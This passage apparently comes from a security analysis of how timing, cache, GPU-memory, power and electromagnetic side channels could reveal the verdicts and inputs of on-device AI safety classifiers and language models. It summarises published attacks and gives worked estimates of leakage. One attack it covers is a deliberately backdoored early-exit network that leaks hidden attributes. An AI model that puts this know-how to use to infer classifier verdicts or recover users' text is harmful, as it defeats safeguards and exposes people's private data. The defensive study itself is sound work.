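An early-exit network applies the same idea inside a single model. It has small classification heads, called exits, at several depths, and it stops at the first one that is confident enough. For a classifier with two outcomes and a score sᵢ at exit i, it stops at the first exit where

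max(sᵢ, 1 − sᵢ) ≥ c

and c is the confidence that the designer requires. With c = 0.9, a score of 0.95 stops the network and so does a score of 0.05. The exit shows how clear the case was, but the two verdicts can look identical. It points to a verdict only when one kind of item is easier to recognise than the other.

In *Timing Channels in Adaptive Neural Networks*, Akinsanya and Brennan (2024) found that response times can help an observer guess whether a skin mole in a picture is benign or malignant. They ran several networks on a MacBook Pro with an M1 Pro chip and timed the responses from another computer on the local network, averaging five measurements per picture. Half the moles were malignant. For ordinary networks, which do the same work for every picture, guesses based on timing were right 46% to 50% of the time, no better than chance. For RANet, which processes a picture at low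 resolution first and continues only if its confidence is too low, the guesses were right 72% of the time. Among the fastest 23% of pictures, they were right 95% of the time, because RANet classified many benign moles quickly but few malignant ones.

If a safety classifier had the same imbalance, its timing would often suggest that a person's item was safe but seldom reveal that it was flagged. The RANet figures imply that about 44% of benign pictures finished fast, but only about 2% of malignant ones. If safe and flagged items followed the same pattern and the classifier flagged 5% of items, a fast run would lower the chance that an item was flagged from 5% to about 0.3%, while a slower run would raise it only to about 8.5%. The leak was generally weaker in cascades and early-exit networks that chose among ten classes, but a safety classifier often has just two.

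A dishonest supplier could create a stronger link on purpose. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing the Exit*, trained image networks so that pictures with a chosen property tended to leave at a chosen exit. The property could be unrelated to the network's task, so a model that estimates age could reveal ethnicity. Across ten properties, 79% of the pictures that left at the chosen exit had the property, and 71% of the pictures with the property left there. The networks lost less than 1.3% of their accuracy, so a customer who tested only accuracy would probably notice nothing.

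In these tests, the attacker used timing to identify the exit with more than 99% accuracy. The attacker was a cloud company that supplied the model and ran the computers. On a phone, the supplier would need its own program on the device to take the measurements. A company that sells both apps and classifiers to other developers could plausibly have one.

Padding can hide which exit an item took, but *Auditing Membership Leakages of Multi-Exit Networks* (2022) notes that making every item wait for the maximum time removes the speed advantage of early exits.

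### The shape of a picture

A model that reads pictures has to fit them to its input. Older models shrink every picture to the same square, so every picture takes the same amount of work. Many newer ones cut a picture into tiles to preserve detail, and the number of tiles depends on its shape. LLaVA-NeXT, an open vision-language model, which reads both images and text, uses a grid of m by n tiles and adds one reduced view of the whole picture:

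N = m × n + 1

A portrait picture with a 1 by 2 grid gives three pieces, and a square one with a 2 by 2 grid gives five.

Hadad and Mordechai Guri measured the effect on two desktop computers, using 250 synthetic pictures per category. On a machine with an Intel processor, a portrait picture took 49 seconds and a square one took 111. A faster AMD machine took 18 and 29 seconds. If time depended only on the number of pieces, the square picture would take 5/3, or 1.67, times as long as the portrait. The AMD machine's ratio was close, at 1.61, but the Intel machine's was 2.27, so something besides the number of pieces must have slowed it down. An older model that uses fixed squares took nearly the same time for every shape, which supports the view that tiling causes the leak.

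For pictures of the same shape, the time differed by less than 3% between kinds of content. To tell the kinds of content apart, the two researchers counted cache misses, which occur when a processor has to fetch data from main memory because it isn't in the cache. On the Intel machine, pictures resembling X-rays caused 17.9 billion misses on average, and random noise caused 16.9 billion. The gap of one billion remained when other programs kept two more cores busy.

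They then combined time and cache misses to sort pictures into four classes. Medical reports and chest X-rays were always portrait, while encrypted data and technical drawings were always square. A small decision tree, which sorts items through a short series of yes-or-no questions, chose the right class 84% of the time and never confused the two shapes. Using shape alone would have meant guessing between two classes, with about 50% accuracy, so the rest of the accuracy came from the cache counts.

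The cache signal was absent on the AMD machine, where X-rays and noise both caused 4.6 billion misses. This is probably because the AMD processor has a larger shared cache, at 64 megabytes compared with 30 on the Intel processor. Hadad and Guri expect a stronger signal on small devices, which have smaller caches, but they tested only desktops.

Several features of the experiment favour the attacker. The researchers generated the pictures and assigned a shape to each class. They took the times from the model software's own log, which an ordinary program cannot read, although the logged phase made up more than 95% of each run. They also lifted Linux's restrictions on cache counters while collecting the data. The model wrote text about the pictures and did not judge whether they were acceptable. If a safety classifier tiles its input, the same timing could distinguish a tall screenshot from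 a square photograph, but it would not by itself reveal the verdict on either.

### Sensing another program's work

Phones give programs less information about the CPU's load than Linux desktops do. According to Wang et al. (2023), iOS gives apps only device-wide figures, such as total CPU and memory use, while Android has a history of leaking figures for individual programs. Android has tightened access since version 6, but *ProcHarvester* (Spreitzer, Kirchengast et al.) points to later attacks that used the device-wide figures still available.

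Graphics hardware has leaked information too. *Eavesdropping User Credentials* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) used GPU performance counters on several Android phones to infer what a user typed into another app, and got more than 80% of the credentials right. Redrawing a keyboard takes much less work than generating an answer with a language model, so a phone that exposes such counters could well expose a classifier's activity.

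A program can also time its own work on the shared processor instead of using the operating system's figures. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) did this with Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), the matrix-multiplication unit in each core of Intel's recent Xeon server processors. To save energy, the chip powers the unit down in stages when it is idle, and powering it back up takes time. A multiplication took about 50 processor cycles when the unit was fully powered. After increasingly long idle periods, it took about 600, 6,000, 9,000 and 20,000 cycles (the last is about 10 microseconds).

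A program's own multiplication is fast if something has used the multiplication unit recently and slow if the unit has been idle. The program can therefore detect work that has already ended, without timing the other program.

The team tested the method on a six-layer network that recognised handwritten digits and had an early exit after the second layer. They made the early and full routes take essentially the same total time, so timing the network itself would not have revealed which route it took. In 20,000 trials, classifying runs by the wake-up delay was 99.72% accurate and mislabelled full runs as early exits 0.54% of the time. The signal was stronger when the exit saved more work. The chance that a randomly chosen early exit looked more like an early exit than a randomly chosen full run did was 1.0 when the exit skipped four layers and 0.85 when it skipped two. Guessing would give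 0.5.

Kalyanapu and colleagues saw the same delays inside an enclave, a region of memory protected by Intel's SGX trusted execution environment. Code inside the enclave uses the same physical AMX unit as code outside. Intel confirmed the findings, and in June 2024 Lenovo released a firmware update that blocks the most serious variants on its servers.

These results do not carry over directly to phones. AMX is server hardware, the test network was tiny, and the observer had to run on the same core as the network and be able to trigger it. Phone chips also power down idle parts to save energy, so a builder has reason to check for similar delays, but their size on a phone's accelerator is unknown.

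*Security and isolation*, a chapter in an online guide to Apple's Neural Engine, describes tests on hardware closer to the devices in question, the M1 chip that Apple has used in laptops and tablets. The engine runs jobs from all programs one at a time through a single queue, except in a secure mode that reserves it for one program. A test program that sent tiny jobs without pause waited a median of 152 microseconds for each, or 355 microseconds when a second program kept the engine busy. As the second program started and stopped over ten seconds, the delays followed its schedule with no false changes.

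The delay shows that the engine is busy, but not much about the job it is running. Even the smallest competing job added about 178 microseconds, and making the job about 64 times larger only raised the total wait from 333 to 395 microseconds. No data crossed between programs either. When three programs ran different calculations at the same time and checked their own results, all 9,000 were correct.

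The guide estimates the channel's capacity at 20 to 50 bits per second, which seems to be based on the shortest bursts of activity the test program could detect, 20 milliseconds. The tests sent only one message, at 2.5 bits per second, and 14 of its 16 bits arrived correctly. A verdict takes only one bit, so even this lower rate would be enough to leak it if activity on the engine tracked the verdict closely.

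If a device ran both models on the engine, an observer could easily tell ten seconds of text generation from a short burst followed by silence. A small classifier that finishes in a few milliseconds is harder to detect, since the tests did not establish that such a short burst is visible. The observer also has to work out which software caused the activity, because photo and speech features use the engine too. It must also keep running while the user is in another app, which is easy on a Mac, but an iPhone suspends most apps soon after they leave the screen.

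An app that uses only the CPU might still sense a classifier on the NPU, through delays in its own memory access. *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* (2026) cites a finding that a language model on a phone's NPU can make the app on the screen less responsive, because both need memory bandwidth, even when the model's own speed hardly changes. In the M1 tests, heavy copying by the CPU added only 4 microseconds to each Neural Engine job, but this doesn't rule out such delays because the tests measured the opposite effect, how much the CPU slows the accelerator.

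## What memory access reveals about the classifier

A program can tell that a processor is busy by timing its own work. If it shares a cache with a model, it can sometimes also tell which data the model has just read. If that data depends on a word in the prompt or on the classifier's verdict, the program learns something about the text without having access to it.

Any program can time its own reads to tell whether data came from a cache or from main memory, because cache reads are much faster. On an Apple M1 laptop, *EXAM* (Xu, Ding and Fei, 2025) measured about 220 ticks of a fast software clock for data in the system-level cache and about 430 for data from main memory.

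### A toy cache with four sets

A cache holds memory in small blocks called lines, usually 64 or 128 bytes each. A line's address determines which part of the cache, called a set, can hold it. In a toy cache with four sets that each hold two lines, line n goes into set n mod 4, the remainder after dividing n by 4, so lines 2, 6, 10 and so on must share the two places in set 2. Another program has a table of 32 lines, numbered 0 to 31, and reads line 6.

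An observer using Prime+Probe first fills all eight places with its own data. When the other program reads line 6, it pushes one of the observer's lines out of set 2. The observer then rereads its data and finds that a read from set 2 is slow, so it knows that the other program read one of the eight table lines that belong to set 2. If all 32 lines were equally likely beforehand, the observer has gained two of the five bits needed to identify the line. As *ZKCache* (2026) points out, the two programs need to share only a cache for this, not memory pages.

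Flush+Reload identifies the exact line, but it normally requires shared memory. When several programs use the same file, such as a software library, the operating system often keeps a single copy in memory for all of them. If the table is in such a file, the observer can remove line 6 from the cache, wait, and read it again. A fast read means another program used line 6 in the meantime. An observer that checks all 32 lines this way can learn all five bits. *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect* (2026) dates the technique to a 2014 paper by Yarom and Falkner and lists later cache attacks, including one on mobile devices.

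A cruder method, which researchers call a cache occupancy attack, measures only how much of the cache other programs use. "Occupancy" here means space in the cache, not how long a processor is busy. The observer fills the cache, waits, and times one pass over all its own data. A slow pass means other programs have pushed out many lines, but it does not show which ones. In the toy cache, reading lines 6 and 9 looks the same as reading lines 0 and 3. Hadad and Guri's counts of cache misses were also totals.

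Which caches an observer can measure also depends on where it runs. It generally has to share a CPU core to measure that core's private L1 cache, but it can measure a cache that serves several cores, or both the CPU and the GPU, without running on the same core.

### Why language models are exposed

Most of a language model's memory traffic does not depend on the text. A dense model uses all its weights for every token, so it reads the same weights whether the token is "cat" or "unsafe". The exceptions are two table lookups, one at each end of the network.

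Before the network can process a token, it needs a list of numbers that represents the token, called an embedding. The model stores these lists in a table W with one row for every token in its vocabulary, and token number t selects row t:

**e** = W[t]

Anyone who learns which row the model read therefore learns the token. The model does this lookup for every token in the prompt, and again for each token it generates, because it reads its own output before generating the next one.

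The software then turns each generated token number back into text, using another table that holds fragments of text. This step, called detokenization, normally runs on the CPU, even when the network runs on a GPU.

Some models also choose which weights to use according to the text. Mixture-of-experts models, for example, use only some of their weights for each token. *Detokenization Leaks* (Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack by Ding and colleagues in which these choices revealed enough to reconstruct answers. Apple's 20-billion-parameter on-device model might leak in a similar way, but it would reveal less because it changes which weights it uses less often than once per token.

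### Recovering text from CPU caches

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Said*, applied Flush+Reload to the embedding table. Most software for running models locally maps the model file into memory, so an unprivileged spy program could open the same file for reading and share the operating system's copy. The spy then checked one address in every row of the table, or 32,768 addresses for Llama 2. It never sent the model a prompt and did not need to study that installation beforehand.

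The raw readings had gaps and false tokens. Because a model generates tokens at a fairly steady rate, a token that appeared at an unexpected time was probably an error, and a long pause suggested a missing one. The team trained a language model to repair the text using this timing. Prompts were harder to recover because a model processes many prompt tokens together, so the readings lose their order. Another language model reordered them, using the recovered answer as context.

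The team tested five models with roughly 3 to 10 billion parameters on a desktop with an Intel Core i9-13900K processor. Compared character by character, the recovered answers matched the originals by 94.8% on average, and the recovered prompts by 82.7%. For one set of prompts, which averaged about 180 to 210 tokens, the match was only 32% to 34%.

Gao and colleagues also report recovering the meaning of 99.9% of prompts, but that figure is weak evidence about the prompt lookups. In a separate comparison, the success rate was 99.7% with the prompt readings and still 95.8% without them, because a recovered answer usually makes the question easy to guess. The character match is more informative, since it fell from 76.2% to 55.2% without the prompt readings.

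The attack worked on all ten software packages tested when the model ran on the CPU, and on nine when it used a GPU. The exception was Hugging Face Transformers, which looked up the embeddings on the GPU, so the lookups left no trace in the CPU's caches.

Weiss and colleagues avoided both requirements, the shared model file and the embedding lookup on the CPU, by targeting detokenization. The text table is private to the program, so they had to use Prime+Probe. They measured the L1 cache of an Intel processor, which has 64 sets. For a simple table that starts at a page boundary, token number r touches

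set = ⌊(r × E mod 4096) / 64⌋

where E is the size of a table entry in bytes, 4096 is the size of a memory page, 64 is the size of a cache line, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. Suppose that each entry takes 32 bytes. Token 1,000 starts at byte 32,000, the remainder after dividing by 4,096 is 3,328, and the token falls in set 52. In a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, about 500 tokens share each set. Even a perfect reading therefore provides only 6 of the roughly 15 bits needed to identify a token.

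The observer also has to measure at the right moment. The table is private, but the code that reads it is in a shared library, so the team used Flush+Reload on the code to detect calls. This caught 97.66% of 1.2 million calls with no false alarms.

A classifier trained to name the token from a single reading was still right less than 1% of the time. The team instead sorted the readings into 64 groups and trained a language model to translate sequences of groups into text, relying on the need for the result to make sense as language. On an older laptop and desktop, with text from a general chat dataset, 26% to 62% of reconstructed openings and 57% to 87% of complete answers counted as successes.

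A language model judged these results leniently. It accepted a sentence about cyanobacteria and fungi as a reconstruction of one about fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome because the rest of the sentence was nearly the same. The main tests also combined separately recorded cache readings with text from datasets. When the team attacked a live OpenClaw agent running Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, the success rate on openings was 30%, down from 62% in the matching controlled test.

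### Observing a GPU through Apple's system-level cache

Both of those attacks observed work on the CPU. On Apple's chips, a CPU program can also observe work on the GPU, because the CPU and GPU share the system-level cache.

In the EXAM tests, Xu and colleagues measured total use of that cache on laptops with M1, M1 Pro and M3 Pro chips. Some of their attacks ran as scripts in a web page, so the victim did not have to install anything. From eight seconds of readings, they could identify with 87% to 92% accuracy which of 100 websites someone was visiting. In some tests, the script ran in a different browser from the one the victim was using.

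The team could also infer some of what was on the screen, because the GPU used more memory to draw white areas than black ones. Using a native program and a completely still display, they recognised a single large digit 91% of the time after measuring for about five minutes. With three digits, accuracy fell to 21%, and they could not determine the order. Measuring total cache use therefore works well for recognising large, repeated patterns but poorly for reading detail.

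*SLAC* (Xu, Roy and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated Prime+Probe on the same cache in an M1. The cache holds 8 megabytes, in 4,096 sets of 16 lines of 128 bytes each. Data that the GPU reads goes straight into it, while data that the CPU reads arrives only after other data pushes it out of the CPU's own caches. An observer on the CPU therefore has to load extra data to fill the shared cache. This took about 7 milliseconds from the CPU alone. An observer who could also run work on the GPU filled the cache in 0.7 milliseconds and got cleaner readings.

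The team attacked two small models running on the GPU, TinyLlama with 1.1 billion parameters and GPT-2 Medium with 350 million. Each row of TinyLlama's embedding table takes up 4 kilobytes, or 32 cache lines, which fall into a block of 32 cache sets. The 4,096 sets therefore form 128 groups, and each token touches one group. An observer using only the CPU identified the right group for 99% of generated tokens. Each group contained, on average, about 23 of the 3,000 most common tokens, so the team used a copy of the same model to pick the most plausible token in the group.

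| What the observer recovered | Using the CPU only | Using the GPU as well |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword in the prompt | 76–81% | 91–95% |
| Tokens in the answer | 71–85% | 76–89% |

The paper's headline figures, 94.8% for keywords and 88.9% for answer tokens, are its best results with help from the GPU. The keyword test was also easier than reading free text, because every prompt contained exactly one item from a known list (1,000 diseases or 100 stock symbols) and the observer had recorded each item's cache pattern beforehand. The leak is still real, since a random guess would have been right only 0.1% of the time for diseases and 1% for stock symbols.

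Timing may be the hardest part to reproduce outside a laboratory. The team filled and checked the cache around each embedding lookup. At two bytes per weight, TinyLlama takes up about 2.2 gigabytes, and the GPU reads most of that for every token. These reads pass through an 8-megabyte cache and would quickly erase the traces of a 4-kilobyte lookup. An observer on someone else's computer would have to find the short interval between the lookup and the rest of the network's computation.

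The two Apple papers disagree on how the cache chooses which line to replace. *EXAM* found that the choice did not depend on the order of use, while *SLAC* found that the cache replaced the oldest line first. Apple does not publish these details, so a builder should test the chip in question rather than rely on either description.

### LeftoverLocals

*LeftoverLocals* (2024), a disclosure by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a simpler failure. GPU programs use small areas of fast memory, called local memory, as working space. Some GPUs did not clear this memory between programs, so an ordinary program could read what the previous one had left there.

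The company tested 11 devices and found the flaw in GPUs from Apple, Qualcomm and AMD. Google found it in some GPUs from Imagination. On a large AMD desktop card, an attacker could collect about 181 megabytes while a 7-billion-parameter model answered one query. The most useful part was the input to the model's last layer, a list of numbers taking up about 4 kilobytes. With that list and the model's published weights, the attacker could repeat the last layer's calculation and recover the answer with few errors. The demonstration used a modified version of the model's software, in which the company had replaced one multiplication routine with its own.

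LeftoverLocals was a direct data leak, in which the attacker read the victim's data rather than inferring it from timing or cache use. Vendors can close such a leak completely by clearing the memory before another program can run. One AMD driver did clear the memory, but as a separate job, so a hostile program could run first. A cache side channel comes from sharing the cache, so it persists even when no program can read another's data.

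By the disclosure in January 2024, Apple had confirmed fixes in its A17 and M3 chips, but a MacBook Air with an M2 still appeared to leak. Qualcomm had patched some devices and Imagination had released a fix, while AMD was still investigating. Nvidia and Arm said their GPUs were not affected.

A leak of this kind would be especially damaging for a safety classifier with a classification head. An attacker who found the head's input, **x**, in uncleared memory and had a copy of the head's weights could calculate the exact score. Any of the cache attacks would reveal far less.

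### What a verdict could leave in the cache

None of these studies attacked a safety classifier. What they imply for one is an inference from how each type of classifier works.

A classifier that writes "safe" or "unsafe" as a token can use the same two tables as any other language model. Its verdict is easier to infer than ordinary text because the observer has to distinguish only two known tokens. If tokens fell into TinyLlama's 128 groups at random, the two verdict tokens would have less than a 1% chance of sharing a group.

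Suppose that an observer misreads the verdict 0.8% of the time, the rate at which the CPU-only attack picked the wrong group for TinyLlama. If the classifier flags 5% of items, the chance that a "flagged" reading is right is

0.05 × 0.992 / (0.05 × 0.992 + 0.95 × 0.008) ≈ 87%

That may be too low for these laboratory conditions, since most wrong readings would point to a group that neither verdict uses, so the observer could discard them. On a busy device, the error rate would be higher.

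Small choices in the software determine whether these lookups happen. The model looks up the embedding of its verdict only if it generates another token afterward, so stopping after one token avoids that lookup. The software reads the detokenization text table only if it converts the verdict token into text, and it can compare token numbers directly instead. A developer who takes the score from the probability of "unsafe" avoids both lookups. To compute that probability, the last layer normally calculates a value for every token in the vocabulary, so it reads the same weights whatever the outcome.

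A classifier that writes a rationale leaks more than one that outputs only a verdict, because each word of the rationale passes through the tables. An observer who recovered one sentence would learn much more than the verdict, since the rationale may name the topic that made the request unacceptable.

A classification head multiplies all of **w** by all of **x** every time, so it has no table lookup that depends on the verdict. An activation probe does much the same. But a text classifier with a head still looks up the embeddings of the user's words, so it can leak the input even though it does not leak the verdict this way. When the classifier is separate from the generative model, an observer has two chances to read an allowed prompt, one from each model's embedding table, but only one chance to read a blocked prompt, which never reaches the generative model. An image classifier without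 a text input has no token table to observe.

The code that runs after the verdict could be a more serious weakness, because it affects every type of classifier. Weiss and colleagues detected calls to one function in a shared library almost perfectly. If a device runs a function only when it blocks an item, and that function is in a library that other programs can map, an attacker might use Flush+Reload to learn the verdict without observing the model. A builder can check for this leak by comparing which shared code runs after each verdict.

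Total cache use adds less. It would probably show the generative model starting after an allowed prompt, much as processor occupancy does.

### What a phone changes

Separation between apps blocks some of these attacks. The attack by Gao and colleagues works only if the spy can open the model file or the operating system merges identical memory from different programs. On a phone, an app normally cannot open a model in another app's private storage. A model that comes with the system needs a separate check, because every app may be able to read its files.

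Weiss and colleagues' attack depends on Intel's Hyper-Threading, which lets two programs run on one core at the same time. Phone processors generally have no equivalent, so the published attack would not work on them. Many laptops have Hyper-Threading. The team counted 638 Intel processors released between 2015 and 2024 with the feature.

The Apple attacks target hardware closer to a phone's, but the researchers ran them on Macs. An iPhone suspends most background apps, so a spying app would have little time to take measurements. Trail of Bits also could not run a GPU program in the background on a phone while another app was in the foreground. The CPU-only column of the SLAC results is therefore the better guide for phones, and the GPU column applies to laptops.

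Noise limits all of these attacks. In the EXAM tests, most background programs made little difference, but video calls and video playback filled the cache and hid the signal. A generative model that reads gigabytes of weights would probably also hide the signal of a small classifier running beside it. An input check that runs alone, before the generative model starts, would be easier to observe.

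A larger vocabulary makes it harder to recover text, but not necessarily the verdict. Weiss and colleagues had less success with Llama 3, which has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, than with Phi-3-mini, which has 32,000, because more tokens shared each set. An observer trying to recover the verdict would still be choosing between two tokens, however large the vocabulary.

Results also vary between chips. *Characterizing the Variance Envelope* (2026) reports clear Prime+Probe signals on Intel and Arm processors but none on AMD's Jaguar, even though the Jaguar's clock was precise enough to detect them. The first version of Gao and colleagues' program produced 5.6 million false readings per second on a recent Intel chip because the processor was fetching data in advance. They fixed this by changing how the program stored its addresses. Xu and colleagues expect the SLAC attack to work on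 the M2 after recalibration, but warn that the M3 manages GPU memory differently. A newer chip may therefore stop a published attack without removing the underlying leak.

Most of these attacks also need a profile, a set of readings that links known text to cache patterns on the target device. Weiss and colleagues collected one with 250 unusual prompts in about six minutes, or with about 7,650 ordinary-looking ones in three hours. A profile of two verdict tokens should take far fewer prompts. A classifier that runs as a system service may make profiling easy, because any app that can call it can submit its own items and record the cache pattern for each verdict. Restarting the service moves its tables in memory and makes the old profile useless, but the app can collect another.

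## What power use and electromagnetic emissions reveal

A classification head reads the same weights in the same order for every item, which hides the verdict from someone who can observe only a cache. But the energy it uses can still vary slightly with the numbers it multiplies. Some software can read power figures, and a person with a probe can measure the weak electromagnetic field that the changing current produces around the chip.

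Software readings often arrive only a few times a second and mostly show how long and how hard a processor worked. A probe can take billions of readings a second, and researchers have used one on small development boards to recover a classifier's output and single words from a language model. None of these experiments measured a safety classifier, so any conclusion about whether its verdict would leak is an inference.

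### Why the numbers matter

A chip stores each bit as a high or low voltage. Switching a bit from one to the other costs energy, while leaving it alone costs almost none. The usual approximation for the power that switching consumes is

P = α × C × V² × f

where C is the circuit's electrical capacitance, V is the supply voltage, f is the clock frequency, and α is the fraction of the circuit that switches in each clock cycle. The instructions in a program affect α, and so does the data.

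Suppose a register, a small store inside the processor, holds the number 15, or 00001111 in binary. Replacing it with 14 (00001110) switches one bit, while replacing it with 16 (00010000) switches five, even though the instruction and the number of clock cycles are the same. Engineers call the number of bits that differ the Hamming distance, and use it as a rough estimate of the energy the change uses.

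A classification head computes **w** · **x** by adding up many products, and each running total overwrites the one before. The weights stay the same for every item, but **x** depends on the user's input, so the pattern of bit switching does too.

Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, isolated this effect on a programmable chip. They studied language models that compress earlier conversation into a fixed-size block of numbers, called a recurrent state. The chip multiplied a fixed list of 128 numbers by 128 numbers from each person's state, always in the same order and on the same schedule. Using power traces, which are records of power over time, the team correctly identified which of four conditions appeared in the conversation for 49 of 64 invented people, compared with about 16 expected from guessing.

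That calculation has the same form as **w** · **x**, so a classification head could leak in the same way. But the laboratory conditions made the leak much easier to measure. The chip ran at 10 megahertz, hundreds of times slower than a phone's processor, and repeated each small step at least 1,600 times per person. A classifier normally does the calculation once per item.

### Power readings available to software

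Drivers and operating systems report power use so that programs can manage heat and battery life. PLATYPUS, an attack disclosed in 2020, used these reports to recover encryption keys from Intel processors without special privileges. Each reading covered many encryptions, so the attack depended on repetition. Linux later restricted access to the readings.

Hertzbleed, published in 2022, recovered a cryptographic key without a power reading, by timing a server's replies over a network. A processor near its power limit lowers its clock frequency, so data that takes more energy to process can also take longer. Giving every item the same amount of work therefore does not guarantee that every item takes the same time. A feature for managing power created the leak, as with the Intel matrix unit that powers down when idle.

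Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) later applied power readings to language models in *Energon*. They measured the power and temperature of Nvidia GPUs with Nvidia's monitoring tool, which any user could run. They started with a laptop GPU and a small translation model. Power rose in visible steps, to about 6 watts while the model processed a sentence and about 20 watts while it generated the translation.

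In their main tests, the team took about seven readings a second for two minutes from an A40, a data-centre GPU, while a language model ran continuously. They identified which of four families the model belonged to with 89% accuracy on average. In the two families they examined further, they distinguished the versions every time. Accuracy on the families stayed at about 89% when another program was multiplying matrices on the same GPU. However, the observer only had to choose among eight known models and learned nothing about the text.

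The laptop measurements matter more for a safety classifier, because which model a phone runs is seldom a secret. If a GPU's power rises when a model starts writing, readings about 140 milliseconds apart would show whether the generative model ran after the input check. A ten-second answer would span about 70 readings, and a check lasting a tenth of a second would span one at most. An observer would learn roughly what it could learn by measuring occupancy, without sending its own work to the processor. The readings would be too far apart to expose the last step of a classification head, which lasts far less than one millisecond.

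Fu and colleagues also measured a GPU, the Nvidia A100, which is again a data-centre product. Nvidia's software can divide this GPU into partitions with separate memory and processing units, but the power sensor covers the whole card. The victim model ran in one partition. Using an account without special privileges, the researchers sent the model requests and read the card's total power, but received none of the model's answers.

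The model was a mixture of experts, so a person's earlier conversation influenced which weights it used. The observer had it process the same public text for one private session and 15 copies of a session the observer already knew. If the private session needed experts that the copies did not, the job took longer. In a validation test, the difference averaged about one second in a run of roughly 30 seconds. The observer could tell when the job ended because the power dropped.

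From four such comparisons, the team estimated each person's age in years. Across 60 synthetic authors, the estimates were wrong by 9.64 years on average, compared with 11.33 for always guessing the median age of the training group. This small gain required more than five minutes of measurement per author and a service that let the observer add requests to other people's sessions. Because the team used the power meter only to measure timing, this result is evidence of a timing leak that crosses a partition. The evidence for data-dependent power comes from the programmable chip.

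Phones offer different readings from data-centre GPUs. Sanjaya and Mishra (2026), in *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning*, describe a 2026 attack by Ehsan, Niu and Zhang in which an unprivileged Android app used energy readings to infer whether a mobile agent's training data included particular examples. The attack worked because early exits and similar shortcuts made the agent's energy use depend on its input. The attacker had to insert crafted examples into the training data, which limits the threat. But the energy use of a safety classifier with early exits would also depend on its input, so an app might be able to estimate how clear-cut an input was without measuring timing.

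### Probes and small classifiers

Someone who can reach the device can measure its power use directly by connecting an instrument to the power supply, or pick up the chip's magnetic field by holding a small loop of wire near it. An oscilloscope records the signal in enough detail to show separate layers of a network.

Sanjaya and Mishra took the first approach with two microcontrollers, the simple processors found in appliances and sensors. Each ran small networks that sorted pictures into ten classes. They mainly wanted to find out whether a picture had been in a network's training data, but for one network they also tried to read its output from the power trace. They identified its output class correctly 62.2% of the time, while always guessing the most common class would have been right 11.1% of the time. They averaged five measurements of each picture to reduce noise.

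The scores leaked much less. The team tried to place the gap between the two highest scores in one of nine ranges. Averaged across the ranges, they were right 20.9% of the time, compared with 11.1% by chance. If a safety classifier behaved similarly, a power trace would reveal more about the verdict than about the score. That would make the trace less useful to someone searching for the classifier's mistakes, since the score is a much better guide than the verdict.

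*Real-world Edge Neural Network Implementations Leak Private Interactions Through Physical Side Channel* (Liu, van Hoek and colleagues, 2025) describes ScaAR, an attack that infers a neural network's output class from one electromagnetic trace per picture. The attacker first records labelled traces on a device of the same kind and trains another network to recognise the classes. On an AMD board with a programmable accelerator, ScaAR correctly identified the victim network's output class up to 93.7% of the time. For the hardest combination of network and pictures, its accuracy was 41%, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

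On a Raspberry Pi 3, a small single-board computer, ScaAR identified the true class of the input picture 96.3% of the time. The network itself classified only 72.4% of such pictures correctly, so this figure calls for some caution. The emissions may contain information that the network fails to use, but a flaw in how the team collected the traces could produce the same result. On the AMD board, a control test with an untrained network found no leak, which makes such a flaw less likely there. The team did not report the same control for the Raspberry Pi.

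Liu and colleagues imagine an antenna hidden near a locked phone while it sorts photographs. Their experiments gave the attacker easier conditions. They slowed the Raspberry Pi to 600 megahertz to suit their oscilloscope, and each device ran one inference task at a time. A phone that is also drawing its screen and running a generative model would be a much noisier target. The attack did tolerate small changes in probe position, since remounting the probe on the AMD board reduced accuracy in one test from 84.4% to 80.0%.

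### Words from a language model

In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) used a magnetic probe to try to read the words a generative model produced. They ran the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on the CPU of a Raspberry Pi 5 and placed the probe against the underside of the board, opposite the processor. Each prompt made the model reply with "hello" and one of 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer" or "depression".

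The team recorded 120,750 traces of the model's last layer, which calculates a value for every token in the vocabulary. They turned each trace into an image of how its frequencies changed over time, trained an image-recognition network on most of these images, and tested it on others. The network named the right word 97.2% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing. Even with only 250 training traces per word, its accuracy was 89%. Networks that received the raw traces were right only 5% to 7% of the time, so a poor result from one method does not show that a device is free of leakage.

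Two features of the experiment made collection easier. The team fixed the processor's clock at 1,500 megahertz, whereas a normal device changes its speed with load and temperature. They also had the board send an electrical signal, called a trigger, at the start of the last layer. They suggest that an attacker could find this point by matching patterns in the traces, but they used the trigger to crop both the training and test traces.

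Words outside the training set were much harder to recover. For 25 such words, the team ranked all 128,256 tokens by how well they fitted the trace. The right token was among the top 100 in 67% of traces, but never in the top five. The wrong guesses were often related in meaning to the right word. In an early version, traces for "clinic" produced guesses such as "doctor" and "patient". An observer who could do this to a safety classifier that writes a rationale might learn the general topic of a blocked request without recovering a sentence.

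### What a verdict might leave in a trace

A classifier that writes "safe" or "unsafe" as a token uses the same kind of last layer as the model on the Raspberry Pi 5. An observer should find it easier to identify the word when there are two possibilities instead of 50. If the 2.8% of wrong guesses were spread evenly over the other 49 words, the chance of mistaking a given word for one specific other word would be less than 0.1%.

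The comparison makes the observer's task look easier than it is, however, because the main experiment contained very little variety. With a fixed prompt, the model computes essentially the same numbers each time it writes the same word, so the 120,750 traces were repeated measurements of only 50 calculations. A safety classifier judges a different text each time and reaches "unsafe" through different numbers, so the observer would have to learn what all those calculations have in common.

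Alhalawani and colleagues found some evidence of a common pattern. They compared the lists of numbers entering the last layer, using a similarity measure that equals 1 when two lists point in the same direction. Lists for the same word after different prompts scored 0.82 on average, and lists for different words after different prompts scored 0.60. But the prompts were 17 ways of asking for the same short reply, so they varied far less than the inputs a classifier receives in real use.

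Taking the score from the probability of "unsafe" avoids the lookups that cache attacks exploit. It would probably not help against a probe, because the chip still does the multiplication that leaked on the Raspberry Pi.

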